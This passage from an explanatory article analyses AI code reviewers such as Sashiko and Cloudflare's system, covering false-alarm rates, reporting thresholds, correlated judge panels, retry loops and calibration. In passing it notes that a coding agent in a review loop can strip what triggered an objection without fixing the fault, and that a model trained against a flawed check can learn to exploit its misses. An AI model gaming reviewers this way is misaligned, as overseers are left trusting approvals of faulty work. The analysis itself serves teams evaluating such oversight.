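Gushchin stresses that human reviewers had missed all 1,000 bugs, but the set contains only bugs that had already got into the kernel, so people would score zero on it however good they were. Comparing Sashiko with human reviewers would also require bugs that people had caught. The 53% is still a useful result because it shows that the tool can find many bugs that people let through.

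The evidence on false alarms is much weaker. Gushchin read Sashiko's reviews and concluded that the tool was rarely completely wrong but sometimes raised nitpicks. Sashiko's documentation gives a false-positive rate within 20%, with most of those findings in a grey area, but this is based on a limited number of reviews read by hand. Gushchin asked for a collection of kernel changes that experts had confirmed to be correct, which would allow a proper measurement of false alarms.

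Andrew Morton, who oversees the kernel's memory-management code, wanted to make Sashiko required in reviews of that code, citing its hit rate of about 60%. Another maintainer, Lorenzo Stoakes, replied that the 60% was the share of reviews containing a real bug, so the share of correct comments had to be lower, according to *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026).

The share of reviews that report a real bug is a poor guide to how many false comments a maintainer should expect. The same analysis, by a Microsoft employee, extracted 466 findings from 204 reviews of memory-management patches, or about 2.3 per review. Suppose that 60% of these reviews reported at least one real bug. If each of those had only one real finding, 26% of all findings would be real. If all their findings were real and each of the other reviews had a single false one, the share would be 82%.

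Kernel developers have reached very different conclusions from using Sashiko. Guenter Roeck wrote in *Stop false review statements* (2026) that after several weeks he trusted its feedback significantly more than human reviews. Another developer in the same discussion promised to reject every approval tag that such tools produced. In July, Linux creator Linus Torvalds rebuked opponents of AI in a dispute over Sashiko and called AI a useful tool (Ferreira, 2026, *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*).

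Part of the disagreement is about how much harm a false alarm does. In *Everyone insane or what?* (2026), a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, the developer pbonzini said that most developers he had talked to found Sashiko's false-positive rate acceptable, and compared a false alarm to a question from a human reviewer. A reader, pm215, objected that answering a person's mistaken question at least teaches that person something, while a tool's false alarm helps nobody. Pbonzini replied that it can show where the code needs an explanatory comment. By Google's definition, such a finding would not be an effective false positive.

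### When a convincing false alarm adds a bug

False findings can lead to new bugs as well as waste time. In *False positive identification rate* (2026), another discussion on LWN, a reader called iabervon pointed out that an author convinced by a false finding may "fix" correct code and break it, although people tend to assume the author will do nothing. A reviewer that caught half the bugs but led authors to add twice as many as it caught would make the code worse. The test on 1,000 known bugs would not reveal this, because it counts only the bugs that Sashiko found.

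A user called Paf thought the worry was overblown, having never seen Sashiko firmly call something a bug and be wrong, though Paf found its less certain comments to be of lower quality. The nearest case in these discussions is in *Neat*, where calvinowens (2026) wrote that Sashiko had correctly found a bug but proposed confusing solutions. This shows only that a reviewer's suggestions can mislead an experienced developer.

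By a rough calculation, a reviewer's false findings would have to outnumber its real ones by about seven to one before the review added more bugs than it removed. In Farrag's experiment, about 29% of the proposed fixes to correct programs broke them. The calculation uses that rate and assumes that authors act on 40% of false findings and successfully fix 80% of real ones. Each false finding then adds about 0.12 bugs on average, and each real one removes 0.8. If Sashiko's own estimate is right, it produces at most one false finding for every four real ones.

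The 40% and 80% are made up, and kernel developers would probably test a fix before using it. The calculation also treats all bugs as equally harmful, but a reviewer that removed ten trivial bugs and caused one security hole would have done more harm than good.

### Cloudflare's noisy first version

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes how the company tried to make its reviewer less noisy. The first version gave a model the diff and a simple prompt. The model produced vague suggestions, reports of nonexistent syntax errors, and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it.

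The company replaced it with up to seven specialized reviewers, for areas such as security, performance and documentation. Each has lists of what to report and what to leave out. The security reviewer, for example, must ignore risks that depend on unlikely conditions and problems in code that the change doesn't affect. A coordinating model then removes duplicates, nitpicks and findings it judges false, reading the source code in uncertain cases.

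Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system carried out 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests (GitLab's term for pull requests) and reported about 1.2 findings per review. Cloudflare credits much of this low rate to the lists of what to leave out. But it publishes no figures for the first version and no measure of how many findings were true, so the lists may have suppressed reports of real bugs along with the noise. Anthropic's warning about prompts that tell a model to be conservative applies here too.

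Cloudflare is proudest of its low override rate. Engineers can type "break glass" to force an approval, and they did so on only 288 merge requests, or 0.6%. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the system approves most changes, even when it has minor objections, and engineers have no reason to override an approval. Only a critical finding or a risk to the running service blocks a merge. Cloudflare's breakdown lists 7,425 critical findings, so engineers probably overrode a much larger share of the blocked changes than 0.6%. Some overrides may have been for urgent fixes rather than false alarms.

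### Old bugs and repeated reviews

Live projects also show problems that tests on a single review can't, such as patch authors being told about bugs they didn't cause. In the analysis of Sashiko's reviews, 9% of the findings concerned bugs that predated the patch. These findings appeared in 19% of reviews, where they made up 28% of the text on average. A program sorted the findings by their wording, so the percentages are approximate.

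Some of these old bugs are worth knowing about. While checking a change to the storage software TrueNAS, Anthropic's reviewer found an existing bug in nearby code that silently erased stored encryption keys at every synchronization. The finding was correct and important, but someone still had to decide whether the change's author should fix it.

Each correction can also lead to a new review with new objections. A Beko developer complained that later reviews of the same pull request were often redundant. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request at Anthropic went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. It also mentions a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

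Cloudflare's system reviews each merge request 2.7 times on average. In repeat reviews, it gives the coordinating model the previous findings and the developers' replies. If a developer answers "won't fix", the system treats the finding as resolved. This spares the developer a repeated objection, but it also means that resolved findings shouldn't all be counted as accepted.

Repeated or irrelevant objections may lead a team to switch its reviewer off, but the teams in these records mostly kept theirs. To exclude projects that had only tried CodeRabbit, Lin and colleagues required more than 20 pull requests that mentioned the tool, which reduced 6,356 projects to 239. Many of the excluded projects may have been small, but any that gave up on CodeRabbit after a few bad reviews would also have been excluded.

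## Setting the threshold when errors cost different amounts

Trębacz and colleagues call OpenAI's balance between precision and recall "an opinionated guess". A team can improve on a guess by estimating how much harm each kind of error does, then using those estimates to decide how sure a reviewer should be before it reports a finding or rejects a change.

### When a finding is worth reporting

OpenAI wants its reviewer to post findings that make this expression as large as possible:

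P × saved − checking − (1 − P) × false alarm

P is the probability that the finding is correct. "Saved" is the cost the team avoids if it is, "checking" is the time a person spends verifying it either way, and "false alarm" is the further damage if it is wrong. A finding that the reviewer keeps to itself scores zero, so the reviewer should report a finding whenever the expression is above zero. Solving for P gives

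P > (checking + false alarm) / (saved + false alarm)

Suppose checking a finding takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10, because the author loses concentration or trusts the next finding less. If a bug would take up 60 minutes later, the reviewer should report it only when its confidence is at least 15/70, or 21%. For a bug that would take up 10 minutes, the threshold rises to 15/20, or 75%.

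| What catching the bug saves | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 8 hours | 3% |
| 60 minutes | 21% |
| 20 minutes | 50% |
| 10 minutes | 75% |
| 5 minutes | 100% |

A reviewer therefore needs to be much more certain of a nitpick than of a serious bug before posting it. A remark that saves no more time than it takes to check isn't worth posting even if it is certainly true. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

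These figures apply to the least certain finding the reviewer should still post. Most posted findings will be well above the threshold, so a team with a 21% threshold should expect fewer than 79% of them to be wrong.

The 3% threshold in the first row is too low for practical use. The formula counts every false alarm as 10 lost minutes, but Coverity's customers stopped trusting the whole tool when false alarms became common. If we count the lost trust as another two hours per false alarm, the threshold for the eight-hour bug is 21%.

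Better evidence lowers the threshold because the author can check the finding faster. If the reviewer supplies an input that makes the program fail, and running it takes one minute, the threshold falls to 16% for the 60-minute bug and 55% for the 10-minute bug.

Setting a separate threshold for each severity level depends on accurate severity ratings, and reviewers often rate severity too high. If a reviewer rates a 10-minute nitpick as a 60-minute bug and posts it at 21% confidence, the team loses about 11 minutes on average.

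### When to reject a whole submission

For a verdict on a whole submission, the team has to compare two errors. Approving costs the chance of a defect times the cost of a false acceptance. Rejecting costs the chance that the work is correct times the cost of a false rejection. Rejecting is cheaper when

chance of a defect > cost of false rejection / (cost of false rejection + cost of false acceptance)

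If a false rejection wastes one hour and a false acceptance wastes nine, the reviewer should reject anything with more than a 10% chance of a defect.

That chance depends on the defect rate as well as on what the reviewer sees in the code. The reviewer with a d′ of 2 from the first section rejects 84% of defective work and 16% of correct work. The table shows what its errors cost per 100 submissions.

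| Defective submissions per 100 | Approve everything | Reviewer with its usual threshold | Reviewer with the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 hours | 28.6 hours | 28.6 hours |
| 2 | 18 hours | 18.4 hours | 11.1 hours |

The usual threshold happens to be the best one when 10 submissions are defective. When only 2 are, using the same reviewer does slightly more harm than having no reviewer, because it rejects so much correct work.

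At a 2% defect rate, the odds that work is defective start at 1:49. Rejection requires a 10% chance of a defect, or odds of 1:9, so the evidence must be 49/9, or 5.4, times as likely to come from defective work as from correct work. In the bell-curve model, dividing the natural logarithm of that ratio by d′ gives the best c, which is 0.85 here. The reviewer then rejects only 3% of correct work but catches just 56% of defects. A team whose authors become more careful should therefore make its reviewer more lenient, even though each missed defect does as much harm as before.

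### What an approval is worth

An approval lowers the chance of a defect, but a weak reviewer lowers it very little. With defect rate p, false-acceptance rate a and false-rejection rate r, the share of approved work that is defective is

pa / [pa + (1 − p)(1 − r)]

The best systems in CR-Bench-v2 missed about 67% of known defects. Suppose 10 of 100 submissions are defective, and a reviewer approves 67% of the defective ones and wrongly rejects 20% of the correct ones. It approves 6.7 defective submissions and 72 correct ones, so 8.5% of the approved work is defective, compared with 10% before the review. If the reviewer never rejected correct work, that share would fall only to 6.9%. It would fall much further, to 3.4%, if the reviewer still rejected 20% of correct work but approved only 25% of defective work, which is close to the share of vulnerabilities that the newest models missed.

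The 67% may be too pessimistic a figure for verdicts, since a reviewer that misses the known defect can still reject the change for another reason. But Pereira and colleagues sensibly conclude that such agents should assist human reviewers and not decide what gets merged.

### Revising until the reviewer approves

Coding agents often submit a change, revise it when the reviewer objects, and resubmit it until the reviewer approves. Each round gives a faulty change another chance to be accepted. If the reviewer has a 5% chance of accepting it each time, and the errors are independent, the chance of acceptance within ten tries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

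Requiring several reviewers to approve lets through less bad work but blocks more good work. If five reviewers must all approve, each wrongly rejects 10% of good work, and their errors are independent, together they would block 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of good work.

Reviewers' errors are not independent, because some faults are hard for any model to detect and some correct code looks wrong to all of them. The middle column below shows the results if 60% of the errors are on submissions that the reviewer, or the whole panel, gets wrong every time.

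| Outcome | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty work accepted within ten tries | 40% | 21% | 5% |
| Good work blocked by a panel of five | 41% | 24% | 10% |

Correlation makes both figures less alarming but removes most of the panel's benefit. Five independent reviewers that each accept 5% of faulty work would almost never all accept the same fault. But if 3% of faulty work misleads all five, the panel accepts at least 3%.

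Repeated reviews by one model share most of their errors. In Farrag's repeat test, 83% of the rejections of supposedly correct programs recurred. At that rate, a model that wrongly rejects 10% of good work would block about 12% of it if it had to approve each piece twice, compared with 19% if its errors were independent. The real overlap in errors is probably smaller, since some of those programs were defective and deserved both rejections.

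A loop may be closer to the independent case than a panel is, because revised versions of a change differ more than repeated readings of the same text. A loop could even be worse than the independent case, because the agent sees the objections and can remove whatever prompted them without fixing the fault, as the author in the shop example could do by renaming `tmp` to win approval.

A team can limit the total risk of false acceptance without knowing how the errors are related, because the chance of at least one false acceptance can't exceed the sum of the chances on each try. Ten tries at 0.5% each stay within 5%. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a rule for reviews made up of several checks. A running value starts at 1, and each passed check divides it by the highest chance that the check would pass a false claim. Any failed check ends the review with a rejection.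 If that chance is 20%, each pass multiplies the value by 5. To keep false acceptance below 1%, the value must reach 100, which takes three passes. The 20% limit must hold even after earlier checks have passed, so three checks that miss the same errors would not qualify.

### How many opinions a panel contains

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel provides. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. The formula for the number of effective votes is

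effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × average correlation of errors]

where k is the number of judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On 319 of 1,000 items all nine agreed, and they were right on 90.9% of these, while independent judges would have been right on 99.99%.

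Panels can still be worthwhile. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labeling products for online shops, a panel of 21 judges did better than any single judge, even though it was equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a judge from another family helps more than adding another prompt.

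Both panels judged tasks other than code review, and the benefit of a panel varies between tasks. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared one call to a randomly chosen judge with the majority vote of nine calls. On hard science questions, using nine calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and slightly raised the acceptance of right ones. On math problems, it raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, because a third of the wrong answers each convinced at least six of the eight available judges.

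If the agent can try again after a rejection, an over-strict panel costs extra attempts instead of losing good work. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive the exact trade-off for an agent that retries until t checks all accept. In the notation used above, with p now the share of attempts that are wrong, the share of accepted work that is wrong is

paᵗ / [paᵗ + (1 − p)(1 − r)ᵗ]

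and the average number of attempts is 1 divided by the expression in brackets. The table assumes that 30% of attempts are wrong, and that each check accepts 20% of wrong attempts and rejects 10% of right ones. In the last column, half of the false acceptances come from faults that no check can see.

| Checks that must all accept | Average attempts, independent checks | Accepted work that is wrong, independent checks | Accepted work that is wrong, shared blind spot |
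|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.1% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 2.4 | 0.02% | 6.8% |

When checks share a blind spot, five do worse than two. The extra checks reject more correct work but still miss the faults in the blind spot, so work with those faults makes up a larger share of what passes.

### Why later approvals are less trustworthy

The formula from Zhao and colleagues assumes that every attempt is equally likely to be right. But an agent that has failed several times is probably working on a hard task, and its next attempt is more likely to be wrong than its first. In their own experiments, error rates varied sharply from step to step.

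In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write new solutions to HumanEval tasks until one passed the benchmark's original tests, then checked that solution with a much larger set of tests. A correct solution earned 1 point, and a wrong one that had passed the original tests lost a set number of points, from 0 to 8. With a 4-point penalty, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models, even though extra tries lost no points.

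Their simplified model explains the result. It uses figures for Llama 3.1 8B and treats 58% of tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of a correct solution, and the rest as hard, with a 13% chance. In the model, the tests accept every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. The table is calculated from these numbers.

| Try | Chance that the task is hard | Accepted solutions that are wrong |
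|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 16% |
| 2 | 83% | 42% |
| 3 | 97% | 58% |

The tests are equally strict on every try, but the tasks that remain are harder. If accepting a wrong solution does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the agent should stop after the second try, because a solution accepted on the third is more likely to be wrong than right. If the harm is ten times the benefit, even the first try isn't worth making.

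These models are old, and newer ones would solve far more of the tasks at the first attempt. But Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same pattern in math solutions that an automatic check had accepted. Human experts judged 28% of these solutions wrong when the first acceptance came within two attempts, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. A model judge put the last figure at only 24%, so a team that used another model to audit its loop could badly underestimate how many accepted solutions were wrong.

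The number of attempts also affects how strict the reviewer should be. Iyengar used a model to filter an agent's patches for real bugs. When the agent had only one attempt, rejecting every patch that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of bugs it fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter discarded correct patches with nothing to replace them. Iyengar's planning method used no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two and a stricter one for four or more. The test did not penalize wrong patches, so a team for which they cause harm may want a filter even for a single attempt.

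### Whether another round helps

Extra rounds of review can produce more invented issues than real ones. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 pieces of code, documents and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. In one version, the reviewer asked questions, received answers and then reviewed the same work again. Recall rose from 53% to 61%, but false alarms rose from 5.2 to 8.5 per item.

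The second round found about one new planted error for every nine new false alarms. Using the earlier figures for time spent on checking and false alarms, such a round is worthwhile only if catching the average bug saves well over two hours. Song counted any finding that matched no planted error as false, so some of the false alarms may have been real problems. Some findings were about the answers to the reviewer's questions rather than the work.

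Reviewing and revising work in a loop can solve more problems than a single round. Qiu and Gill tested their reviewer and critic on 105 programming problems, with a third agent that edited the code after each review. The loop ended only when the reviewer and critic immediately agreed that there were no flaws. It solved 87% of the problems, while a model working alone and one review followed by one edit each solved 77%. The sample is small, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

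If a coding agent must revise its code until the reviewer reports no issues, a reviewer that often invents issues will keep it editing correct code, and some of those edits will break the code. This kind of loop needs either a reviewer that rarely rejects correct code or a rule that only serious findings trigger another round.

### Round limits and escalation

The simplest safeguard is a fixed number of rounds, but it wastes effort on easy tasks. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) proposes stopping when the text is neither changing nor improving, with a fixed limit as a backup. *AstroReview* (2025), a system for reviewing telescope proposals, uses two similar signals because the writing model sometimes made only superficial edits while the reviewer repeated its comments.

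A loop that has stopped changing may be stuck, so a team shouldn't treat the last version as approved. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), which offers design advice and makes no empirical claims, recommends naming every way a loop can end, never counting an error as success, and requiring human approval for anything irreversible. In code review, a change that reaches the round limit should go to a person with any remaining objections.

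Comparing the time lost to errors with the time a human review takes also shows when to involve a person earlier. Suppose a false rejection wastes one hour, a false acceptance wastes nine hours, a careful human review takes half an hour, and the person is always right.

- Approve if the chance of a defect is below 5.6%, because 5.6% of nine hours is half an hour.
- Reject if it is above 50%, because a wrong rejection then costs less than half an hour on average.
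- Send everything in between to a person.

Human review would never save time if it took more than 54 minutes, because whichever of the model's choices loses less time loses at most 54 minutes on average.

When the reviewer misses 67% of defects, work it approves has an 8.5% chance of being defective, and work it rejects has a 15.5% chance. Both figures fall within the limits for human review, so a person should check everything, whatever the verdict. With the error rates that Farrag measured on short programs, the chances would be about 0.1% and 75%, and the team could act on either verdict.

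Some systems send an item to a person when several models disagree, but this misses faults that all the models overlook. In Kohli's test, the nine judges were unanimous and wrong on 29 items, none of which would have reached a person under this rule.

Farrag notes that nobody has tested repeated-review gates or confidence thresholds for the kind of review in that study. The formulas can rule out clearly bad settings, but a team still has to try the others on its own work.

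### A stricter reviewer in training than in use

OpenAI uses different thresholds for training and for deployed reviews. When it trains a model to write code, it uses automated checks to find as many mistakes as possible, and Trębacz and colleagues consider some oversensitivity acceptable. These checks can use extra information about the task, which removes the need to guess what a developer wanted. The deployed reviewer often has an incomplete specification, and users have to keep trusting it, so it reports fewer problems.

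The rule for a single finding supports this difference. No person reads each finding during training, so checking takes almost no human time. If a false alarm is equivalent to losing one minute, even a bug whose discovery saves only 10 minutes is worth reporting at 1/11, or about 9%, confidence.

False alarms during training still do some harm because a model can learn to satisfy an oversensitive check by writing overly cautious or stylized code. False acceptances may be worse because the model can learn to exploit errors the check misses. OpenAI therefore trains its deployed reviewer as a separate task.

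### Estimating the error rates from planted faults

To use these formulas, a team needs its own reviewer's false-acceptance and false-rejection rates. It can measure them with a seeded sample, in which someone has planted known faults:

1. Collect recent changes and have two people confirm that they are correct.
2. Make a faulty copy of each one, using different kinds of fault and different severities. Song's errors, for example, were of five types and three severity levels.
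3. Review every version in a separate session, with the same prompt and tools as in normal use.
4. Count the faulty versions the reviewer approves and the correct ones it rejects.
5. Review everything a second time to see how often the same errors recur.

If the reviewer approves 20 of 100 faulty changes, the 95% interval for its false-acceptance rate is about 13% to 29%. If it approves none, the true rate could still be around 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 faulty changes with none approved.

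Planted faults are often easier to find than real ones, so the sample should include bugs that previously escaped review. The team should also keep results for easy and hard changes separate, because averaging over them can distort predictions. Iyengar predicted the gain from using nine judge calls on science questions, with 64 attempts per question. Error rates averaged over all the questions gave a prediction of 10.0 points, while each question's own rates gave 4.6. The actual gain was 4.8 points.

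The sampling has to be repeated when the authors start using a different model. Iyengar tested 19 scoring models on math problems. With a fixed threshold, 16 of them passed wrong answers from a larger Llama model more often than wrong answers from a smaller one. After the thresholds were adjusted so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, only 9 did, about what chance would produce.

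### Calibrating the reviewer's confidence

The rule for reporting a finding requires the probability that the finding is true. A model's stated confidence can be a poor substitute for this probability, as it was for the overconfident Gemma model in Mahmud's study. The confidence is calibrated if about 90% of the findings marked 0.9 are real, about 60% of those marked 0.6, and so on.

To check this, a team can group past findings by stated confidence and decide which were real. The sample must include findings that the filter hid, or the team won't learn what a lower threshold would let through. Suppose the results are as follows.

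| Stated confidence | Findings that are real | Report a 60-minute bug (needs 21%)? | Report a 10-minute bug (needs 75%)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 60% | Yes | No |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 35% | Yes | No |
| Below 0.7 | 10% | No | No |

A team that trusted the model's stated confidence of 0.9 would post the 10-minute findings and lose time on them. It should use the measured shares instead, and measure them separately for each severity level if it has enough findings.

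If a team takes these shares from the seeded sample, where half of the changes are faulty, it also has to adjust them to its real defect rate. If 75% of the rejections at some confidence level are right in the sample, only 25% will be right when 10% of changes are faulty. At the costs used above, the team should send those changes to a person instead of rejecting them automatically.
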